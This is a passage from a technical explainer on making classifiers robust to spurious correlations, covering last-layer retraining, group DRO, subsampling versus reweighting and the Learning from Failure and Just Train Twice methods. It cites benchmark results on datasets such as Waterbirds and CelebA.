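Reusing the training data to train a new final layer gives worse results because the network has already fitted those images. Its features for a blond man in the training set differ from its features for a new blond man, so the new layer learns from unrepresentative examples.

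Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the minority groups while the network learned its features and using them only to retrain the final layer. The base network did much worse without them, with worst-group accuracy of 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. But retraining raised these figures to 89.0% and 66.5%, compared with 80.7% and 58.0% when both stages used the minority examples. On Waterbirds the two procedures did about equally well. A few rare examples can therefore improve the final layer more if the rest of the network hasn't seen them.

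Retraining on held-out data doesn't help merely because the data are new. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that retraining the final layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training set, which suggested that the method might not need group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues re-examined this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They varied the bias-conflicting share from about 5% to 50% in both initial training and retraining, while keeping the amount of data in each constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out data to the networks that weren't retrained.

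Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden differences in balance. On Waterbirds, for example, the held-out images came from the better-balanced validation set.

Balancing the classes can still help without group labels, because it also changes the group sizes. LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that some ways of balancing classes harm worst-group accuracy when the whole network is trained on CelebA or CivilComments. Hill and colleagues show that retraining the final layer on class-balanced data can reverse this harm. In their experiments, the retrained network matched the best class-balanced network even when it was first trained with a worse balancing method.

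### What determines the quality of the features?

Last-layer retraining can also show where two networks differ. If they differ before retraining but not after it, the difference was in their final layers. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied this test to standard training and to methods that use group or class labels.

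On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. After their final layers were retrained, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained final layer. Group DRO thus seems to help mainly by finding better weights for the final layer.

The same is true of early stopping and, on most datasets, of strong weight decay. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

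The type of network and its pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the relationship was close to linear. On Waterbirds, a large modern network reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2%. The relationship did not hold for chest X-rays, where retraining seldom helped.

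Waterbirds is a poor test of what networks learn from biased data, because features learned from ImageNet already do well on it. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a final layer to a ResNet-50 with ImageNet features and no training on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after full training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 53.9%, even with a retrained final layer. CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, gives better evidence. A network trained on it from scratch reached 85.0% after its final layer was retrained, compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features alone.

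### Features that training suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen give evidence that networks sometimes fail to represent a useful feature. They trained networks on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, in which two of the three properties each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three to decode and texture the hardest. When colour and shape both predicted the label, shape was harder to decode from some layers after training than before.

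In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 bits as inputs. Half the bits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that requires combining bits. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature did. When the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was more reliable. They could decode the hard feature well only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones.

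Individual input bits could still be read from the network about 80% of the time, so it had kept the bits that make up the hard feature without combining them. Bird photographs are different because a bird's parts and textures are informative even before the network fully combines them, and pretraining supplies many of them. The bit-string networks also had only 256 training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that they are not typical of practical problems. Their own failure with cars and trucks fits the same pattern, since the core feature was much harder than the spurious one and the two agreed in every training image.

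### What retraining leaves behind

The spurious feature can still influence a network that has high worst-group accuracy after retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into malignant validation and test images.

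| Group | Standard training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one that did worst before retraining, so they report a gain from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, the gain is smaller, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch do worst after retraining.

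The patch also still affects accuracy after retraining. In both classes, the network is 13 to 18 points more accurate on images with a patch than on those without one. One possible reason is that all the patches on malignant lesions are pasted, while those on benign lesions are real. Traces of the pasting would then be a new spurious feature that balancing the groups cannot remove.

Le and colleagues also examined individual features. Retraining set 96% of the final weights to zero, which eliminated features that responded mainly to patches. But some remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from heat maps of a few images, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

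Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this mixing more directly, on images with a digit in one half and a photographed object in the other. They replaced one half with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core effect percentage is

core effect / (core effect + spurious effect) × 100%

It was 95.6% for a network trained without a spurious correlation and 69.9% for one trained with it. Retraining the final layer raised the second figure only to 81.6%.

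Chew and Wang attribute the remainder to average pooling, a step just before the final layer in many image networks. Before pooling, a feature has a separate value for each region of the image, and pooling replaces these values with their mean. If a feature has the value 8 on the digit and 2 on the object, the final layer receives 5. It would also receive 5 if the values were reversed, so no final-layer weight can separate the two cases. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one and retrained its weights too, the core effect rose to 95.2%.

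The accuracy gains were smaller, at one to four points over last-layer retraining on six datasets. On Colored MNIST the new step made no difference, because the colour and the digit occupy the same pixels.

Retraining the final layer also does little to reduce some biases of large pretrained networks. When texture and shape conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its final layer on pictures with the original textures removed, which raised this to 34.0%. A network with all its layers trained on those pictures classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

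A dataset balanced for one spurious feature may be unbalanced for another. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues built a dataset with two independent spurious features but group labels for only one in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024). A classifier made robust to the labelled feature could still depend on the other.

### What does the share change?

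Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows how much of the drop in worst-group accuracy comes from the features and how much from the final layer. They trained a small network from scratch on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, then retrained its final layer on digits with random colours. When colour was uncorrelated with class, which here means a bias-conflicting share of 80%, worst-group accuracy was 94.5%. The last two columns divide the drop from that figure between the features and the final layer.

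| Share | Standard training | After retraining | Loss recovered (points) | Loss remaining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 50.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 80.4 | 14.1 |
| 0% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 77.3 | 17.2 |

At a 5% share, a new final layer recovers about 95% of the lost accuracy. The network in the bottom row is a baseline, because none of its training examples separated digit from colour. A share of 0.5% improves on this baseline by only three points and a share of 5% by 14, so the quality of the features depends on the share, mostly at the low end. The final weights are much more sensitive to the share. Between shares of 20% and 5%, accuracy drops by 44 points before retraining and by two points after it.

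Experiments by Hill and colleagues on larger, pretrained networks agree with this. Retraining only the final layer at a given share of bias-conflicting examples gave a worst-group accuracy similar to training the whole network at that share, most clearly on CivilComments. For such networks, the share in the data used to train the final layer matters more than the share in the data used to learn the features.

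However, decoding can make the features look better than they are. Chew and Wang's network still mixed digit and object after its final layer had adapted to balanced data. The share of bias-conflicting examples therefore affects the final layer's weights most, but a strong correlation also leaves core and spurious information mixed in the features. If the share is close to zero and the network was not pretrained, the network may not learn the core feature, and only more bias-conflicting examples in the main training set can correct this.

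## Is it better to oversample the minority or to discard majority examples?

For a large network, discarding majority examples is usually safer. Oversampling the minority can work equally well, but only if training stops early or a strong penalty keeps the network's weights small. Both methods do poorly when the spurious feature is rare, as in MultiNLI, where group DRO performs clearly better.

### The options

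Suppose that every training example has a group label. Let G be the number of groups and L_g(θ) the average loss on group g.

- Loss reweighting and group-balanced sampling (a form of oversampling) give every group equal weight, so both have the objective (1/G) Σ L_g(θ).
- Group subsampling minimises the ordinary average loss on a smaller dataset, with all groups cut to the size of the smallest before training starts.
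- Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, max_g L_g(θ).

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest current loss. The weights therefore depend on how badly the network does on each group, not on the group's size.

A developer without labels for the spurious feature can still balance the classes. The table shows how many training examples remain after each kind of subsampling.

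| Dataset | All examples | After group subsampling | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 224 (4.7%) | 2,226 (46%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5,548 (3.4%) | 48,534 (30%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 9,126 (4.4%) | 205,866 (99.9%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 50,924 (19%) | 61,030 (23%) |

Class subsampling can help or harm the rare groups. In CelebA, it keeps all the blond men and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, it cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The number of bias-conflicting images falls by more than half, while their share stays at 5%.

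### Why weights stop mattering

As noted earlier, reweighting does not change the max-margin classifier that a large model approaches in long training without a penalty. The logistic loss shows why. Write the weights of a linear classifier as a direction multiplied by a length s, and let m be an example's margin when the length is 1. Once the classifier is right about every example, the loss on each is close to exp(−s · m). Giving an example the weight w changes this to

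w · exp(−s · m) = exp(−s · (m − ln(w)/s))

The weight therefore acts like a reduction of the margin by ln(w)/s. Training keeps lowering the loss by increasing s, so this reduction shrinks towards zero. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land needs 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and ln(62) is about 4.1. The extra weight reduces the margin by about 1 when s = 4, but by only about 0.01 when s = 400.

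Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the effect of discarding it does not fade, no matter how long training lasts.

In the earlier example with 3,000 training points, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 300 points, and one that relies on the core feature has to memorise about 476. Reweighting changes neither number. Subsampling keeps the 300 bias-conflicting points and 300 of the others, so a model that relies on the spurious feature still has to memorise 300 points, but one that relies on the core feature has to memorise only about 95.

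Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weighting also fades in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the proportion of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that proportion was about the same for most weightings as for no weighting.

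The networks also tended to agree on individual images. After a majority vote over nine runs of each weighting, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a typical test image the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore stop while the weights still affect the model's predictions.

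An L2 penalty, which penalises large network weights, preserved some of the effect. The formula would suggest this, because the penalty stops s from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The influence of a weight of 62 therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, so a developer has to choose the two together.

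When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one class instead, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss did not correct this. Their data had no deliberately added spurious correlation, so although the experiments show that the effect of the weights fades during training, they don't show how this affects a rare group. Xu, Ye and Ruan later developed a formal theory of why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

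### Group DRO also needs regularisation

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so shifting weight between groups makes little difference. Sagawa and colleagues found this problem in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, where they compared standard training with group DRO under three kinds of regularisation (measures that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely). The figures are worst-group accuracies on new data.

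| Regularisation | Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under default regularisation, group DRO does no better than standard training on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it gains 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that it offers no improvement in this setting is therefore too broad.

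The strong penalty was 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for CelebA. Under standard training it lowered worst-group accuracy, because the network could no longer memorise the rare examples and fit the common ones instead. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training data. Other settings must matter too, since Idrissi and colleagues' best standard run on CelebA used an equally strong penalty and reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%.

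Even with the strong penalty, group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on new images from the smallest Waterbirds group than on its training images. For the largest group, the gap was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose a version that adds C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,498, so the network has to fit the small group more closely.

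### Discarding 97% of the data

In their later study of overparameterised models, Sagawa and colleagues tested group subsampling on CelebA, leaving 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the images. The large network's average error was also slightly lower (11.1% compared with 11.3%).

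Subsampling also reversed the effect that model size had under reweighting. Larger models now had lower worst-group error, as well as lower average error, on CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data. The memorisation argument predicts this, since extra capacity to memorise does little harm once using the core feature requires less memorisation than using the spurious one.

Idrissi and colleagues tuned the alternatives more carefully in the comparison described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracies on each dataset for six of their seven methods, with settings chosen using group labels from the validation set. The last column shows how many points the average falls without early stopping or strong weight decay.

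| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Drop with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12.0 |
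| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for both group reweighting and group DRO. These differences are not statistically significant.

The methods differ much more in the last column, where group reweighting loses 12 points without strong regularisation and group subsampling loses 1.5. We would expect this if the effect of weighting fades during training but the effect of removing examples lasts. Group subsampling is also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through its training data, compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

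This recommendation does not apply to class subsampling, which did worse than standard training on three of the four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling this way can discard most of the worst group by chance.

### The MultiNLI exception

On MultiNLI, group DRO beats the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation there is too mild to warrant full balancing. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features for most of the data.

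Because the cue is so rare, balancing the groups changes training drastically. Subsampling discards 96% of the pairs, while reweighting gives half of the total weight to the 7% that contain a negation word. Group DRO can stop giving these pairs extra weight once the model does well on them. This explanation is plausible, but Idrissi and colleagues did not test it by varying how common the cue is.

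### Does reweighting amount to subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because training ends before the network has seen all the majority examples. If a group has N examples and the sampler has drawn from it k times, the expected number of different examples it has drawn is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

They calculate that their best reweighted model for CelebA was trained on only 44% of the majority images, and say that it stopped after three passes. But the formula gives 44% for a single pass, in which the sampler makes about 40,700 draws from each group, and about 83% for three passes. According to their list of the best settings, this model stopped after about six passes, which would give about 97%. So the comparison with subsampling doesn't explain the result on CelebA.

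The two methods also differ in how often they repeat the rare examples. In one pass over CelebA, group-balanced sampling draws each image of a blond man about 29 times and each image of a woman without blond hair 0.6 times on average. After six passes, each image of a blond man has appeared about 180 times, which gives the network many opportunities to memorise it. Subsampling uses every remaining image equally often.

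Repeating minority examples does the most harm when training is long. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks without early stopping and balanced the classes by oversampling or reweighting. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA.

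Hill and colleagues found a similar decline on both datasets when they oversampled or reweighted the groups themselves. When they retrained only the final layer on group-balanced data from CelebA, subsampling consistently beat oversampling and reweighting.

### Why discarding data can help

The number of examples affects a max-margin classifier even when there is no noise to memorise. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this through the most extreme examples in each class.

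Suppose that there is a single input, and that the max-margin boundary lies midway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. There are 10,000 negatives, normally distributed around −3.5, and 100 positives, normally distributed around 3.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 10,000 draws is typically 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 draws is 2.51. The boundary is therefore at about

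½ · [(−3.5 + 3.85) + (3.5 − 2.51)] = 0.67

The best boundary would be at 0, but the boundary shifts towards the smaller class, which raises the error on new positives from 0.02% to 0.23%. If a researcher discards 9,900 of the negatives, the extremes of the two classes are equally far out on average and the boundary returns to about 0.

This happens only if larger samples contain more extreme examples. If the inputs are spread evenly over a fixed range, 100 examples reach almost to its edge, and adding 9,900 more hardly moves the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data has no such benefit in this case.

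When groups are imbalanced, the most extreme example in a large group usually lies further from its group's centre than the most extreme example in a small group does from its own. This difference tilts the boundary towards the spurious feature. Let ψ be the distance by which the spurious feature shifts a group's centre. If the difference exceeds about 2ψ, the classifier converges to the one it would have learned without the small groups, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error. If the difference becomes negligible compared with ψ, the classifier converges to one that uses only the core feature, even without subsampling.

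Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the relevant data as having "heavy tails", but their results also cover the normal distribution, which their paper classifies as light-tailed. What matters is that the extremes keep growing as the sample gets larger.

The condition is also restrictive. With normal distributions and groups of 10,000 and 100 examples, the extremes of the two groups differ by 1.34 standard deviations, so ψ can be at most about 0.67. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are probably easier to tell apart than this limit allows. The researchers found that the main features of a network trained on Waterbirds have tails, but concluded only that this effect might contribute to the success of subsampling.

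A different theory asks how much any method could gain from the discarded examples. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, consider a rare class with n_min examples and test data in which both classes are equally common. They assume only that the distribution of the inputs in each class changes smoothly. For every learning method, there is then some problem on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

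(1/600) · n_min^(−1/3)

This bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. Even with unlimited majority data, a learner can't tell which class is more likely at a given point without knowing how common the minority class is there. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. A simple method trained on subsampled data achieves the same rate, so in the worst case no method can beat it by more than a constant factor. Chatterji and colleagues prove a similar result for groups whose inputs hardly overlap.

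Real problems are often easier than the worst case. A network learns something about gulls in a forest from photographs of gulls over the ocean, because the bird looks the same in both places. A method that exploits this can gain from the majority examples. In an experiment with two classes of photographs, however, standard methods behaved much as the theory predicts. Adding minority images improved accuracy far more than adding majority images, which made little difference.

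### What balancing costs

Balancing, like last-layer retraining, usually lowers accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 points lower than standard training's on Waterbirds, 1.4 points lower on MultiNLI and 2.8 points lower on CelebA.

Discarding data also lowers accuracy if the discarded examples would have been useful. Chatterji and colleagues list published results for two image datasets in which some classes have ten times as many images as others. On CIFAR-10, subsampling reaches 84.6% accuracy and the best method reaches 87.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the scores are 53.1% and 59.5%. These datasets have imbalanced classes but no deliberately added spurious feature, so the majority images are less likely to mislead the network.

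Reweighting makes better use of the data than subsampling when the model is too simple to memorise its training examples. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) derives the random error of a weighted linear regression with two groups. If 50 of 1,000 examples are in the smaller group and each group gets half of the total weight, the estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from 190 examples. Subsampling leaves only 100 examples. Subsampling is better only when the model could otherwise fit the minority examples and undo the effect of the weights.

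### Is full balance the best target?

Even with unlimited data, the spurious feature keeps some predictive value unless the training set is fully balanced. In the 3,000-point example, training on equal numbers of aligned and conflicting points leads to a 16% error on new bias-conflicting examples. With two aligned points for every conflicting one, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training distribution still uses the spurious feature and misclassifies 26% of new bias-conflicting examples. The argument for an intermediate ratio therefore depends on data being limited.

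Holstege and colleagues find the best compromise for a linear regression in which the two groups have different average outcomes. More weight on the small group reduces the model's systematic error on balanced test data but increases its random error, because the model then depends on fewer examples. If p_train is the small group's share of the training data and p_test its share of the test data, the best share of the total weight is approximately

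p* = (p_test + η · p_train)/(1 + η), where η = σ² · (d + 1)/(n · Δ² · p_train · (1 − p_train))

Here σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features, n the number of training examples, and Δ the difference between the groups' average outcomes. The best weight always lies between the group's share of the training data and its share of the test data.

Suppose that 5% of the training data belongs to the small group, the test data is balanced, there are 99 features, and σ² and Δ are both 1.

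| Training examples | In the small group | Best share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 49% |

The formula is an approximation for large samples, so the first row is only a rough guide. By this formula, full balance would be close to ideal when the small group has thousands of examples, but would give that group far too much weight when it has fifty.

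Holstege and colleagues then used held-out data to learn the best group weights for retraining the final layer of a network. They applied this to five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In 12 of the 15 cases, the learned weights improved the measure they were optimised for by a statistically significant amount at the 10% level. Only five of the gains exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points.

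The gains were larger on Waterbirds, which has the smallest groups. On CelebA, the gain from optimising the loss weights was largest when the researchers used only about 10% of the data. It was smaller with 5%, probably because the held-out set was then too small to choose the weights reliably.

LaBonte and colleagues tested intermediate ratios for whole networks. Their mixture method first discards examples from the larger class until that class is a chosen multiple of the smaller one's size, then samples both classes equally often. The method is equivalent to ordinary subsampling at a ratio of 1:1 and to ordinary oversampling at the original ratio.

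| Dataset | Original class ratio | Best ratio after discarding | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3:1 | 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.7:1 | 1:1 | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 7.8:1 | 3:1 | 77.6% |

Group sizes help explain the difference. In CelebA, the only very small group is in the smaller class, so discarding examples from the larger class does little harm. In Waterbirds, the larger class also contains a rare group, landbirds on water, and full subsampling removes most of it. Changing the sampling probabilities without discarding any examples did worse than the mixture. These ratios are for classes, so they do not directly show the best ratio for groups.

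A developer can also remove the correlation without making the groups equal. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define joint balancing, which weights each example with label y and spurious feature a by

P(y) · P(a)/P(y, a)

This weighting makes the label and the spurious feature independent but preserves how common each is. In Waterbirds, landbirds would still make up 77% of the weight and land backgrounds 74%. Bias-conflicting images would make up 37%, compared with 50% when all groups count equally, so the smallest groups would need less extreme weights.

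Theoretical results on class imbalance also differ on the best balance. *Restoring balance* (2024) finds that equal class sizes are optimal in the limit of unlimited data and a large margin. *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (2024) studies a model in which training without reweighting appears best for learning features if both classes vary equally and the decision threshold is set correctly. Both results concern imbalanced classes, so neither determines the best share of bias-conflicting examples.

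### When balancing does not remove the reliance

Balancing can fail even with the right ratio and plenty of data. Schrouff and colleagues tested several cases in which a network had to classify handwritten digits as small or large, and the spurious feature was the colour of a band of noise at the top of the image. With the original correlation, worst-group accuracy on unbiased data was 38.0%. Joint balancing raised it to 83.6%.

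When the researchers added a second spurious feature, a cross in one of two corners, and balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. When the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy was zero even after balancing. Balancing made the attribute independent of the label, but the colour still gave information about the label.

Balancing can also remove useful information. In another task, a network used the text of an Amazon review to predict whether readers had rated it helpful. In this task the text influences the label, whereas in a bird photograph the label determines what the picture shows. If a hidden factor affects both the rating and the spurious feature, a poor review may be rated helpful because of that factor. Selecting reviews to balance rating and spurious feature then creates a new correlation between the feature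 and the quality of the text.

In this task, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy to 39.9%, from 9.2% with class balancing alone. But accuracy on data like each model's own training data fell from 65.8% to 57.4%. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalizing dependence between the predictions and the spurious feature, without balancing the data first.

On CelebA, the researchers trained a network on 4,096 group-balanced images. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.4%, up from 31.4% without balancing but well below its overall accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%. Based on further tests, the researchers suspect that another attribute of the faces also correlates with hair colour.

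The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares different ways of dividing the same data into groups, using datasets of digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. Resampling and group DRO improved on the baseline with some divisions, but with others they lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

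## What can be done when bias-conflicting examples are not labelled?

Developers can find many bias-conflicting examples without labels by training a network to rely on the spurious feature and checking which examples it gets wrong. On strongly biased benchmarks, giving these examples more weight gives much of the accuracy gain that labels would. Detection is less reliable on photographs than on synthetic images, and the approach can make results worse on data with little bias.

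### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, a method from Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side on the same data. One is an auxiliary biased model meant to learn only the spurious feature, and the other is the main model, which the developer will use. The developer doesn't need to know what the spurious feature is, but has to assume that it is easier to learn than the core feature.

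The auxiliary model minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −ln p. For q above 0, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which gives more weight to examples the model already gets right.

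Suppose that q is 0.7 and that, early in training, the auxiliary model gives the correct label a probability p of 0.9 on a bias-aligned example and 0.01 on a bias-conflicting one. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score for the correct class has size 1 − p, so it is about ten times as large for the conflicting example as for the aligned one. The generalised loss multiplies this gradient by p^q, which is 0.93 for the aligned example and 0.04 for the conflicting one. The conflicting example's gradient is then less than half as large as the aligned example's, so the conflicting example may have little influence on what the model learns.

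The main model uses ordinary cross-entropy, but with a weight on each example that Nam and colleagues call its relative difficulty:

W = auxiliary loss/(auxiliary loss + main loss)

Here is the weight for one invented example of each kind.

| Example | Auxiliary model's p | Auxiliary loss | Main model's p | Main loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
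| Bias-conflicting | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

If 1% of the training examples are bias-conflicting and all examples resemble these two, the conflicting ones receive 16% of the total weight.

The table shows unbiased accuracy with standard training, Learning from Failure (LfF) and group DRO, which needs group labels.

| Share | Colored MNIST: standard | LfF | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: standard | LfF | Group DRO |
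|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

On Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure's gain over standard training grows from 8 points when 5% of training examples are bias-conflicting to 28 points when 0.5% are. It beats group DRO at every share, though group DRO optimizes for the worst group rather than for unbiased accuracy.

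These gains depend on the auxiliary model being strongly biased. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy on Colored MNIST, with 1% of examples bias-conflicting, the main model reached only 49.9% accuracy, no better than standard training. An auxiliary model trained this way learns something about the digits as well as the colours, so its errors don't reliably identify the bias-conflicting images.

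### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a simpler rule. If the error set E contains the training examples that its first, briefly trained network misclassifies, its second network minimises

λ · (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

The constant λ is the upweighting factor for images in the error set E. If E contained exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds, a factor of 19 would give them half of the total weight. But E usually contains bias-aligned images too, and these receive the same factor. If only a third of E is bias-conflicting, even a very large λ gives bias-conflicting images only about a third of the total weight.

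As noted earlier, JTT's large gain on CelebA disappears when the baseline is carefully tuned. On BFFHQ, the faces sorted by age, JTT gains almost nothing even over an ordinary baseline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists an unbiased accuracy of 77.9% for JTT and 77.8% for standard training.

### When the auxiliary model memorises the exceptions

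The auxiliary model also trains on the bias-conflicting examples, so it can memorise them. In the worked example above, suppose the auxiliary model's probability for the correct label of the conflicting example rises from 0.01 to 0.9 while the main model stays the same. The example's weight drops from 0.83 to 0.10, although the main model still gets it wrong.

In *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023), networks trained on CelebA and UrbanCars made steadily fewer errors on the bias-conflicting training images over 30 passes through the data, with both the ordinary and the generalised loss. Stopping early only partly solves the problem, because at that point the network still misclassifies some of the very numerous bias-aligned images. If 1% of a dataset of 10,000 images are bias-conflicting, a 5% error rate on the aligned images would put 495 of them in the error set, alongside at most 100 conflicting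 ones.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues tested how much a better auxiliary model would help by using the true labels to remove images from its training set. The main model still trained on all the images. The figures are unbiased accuracies for Learning from Failure when 1% of training examples are bias-conflicting. In Dogs & Cats, the spurious feature is the animal's colour.

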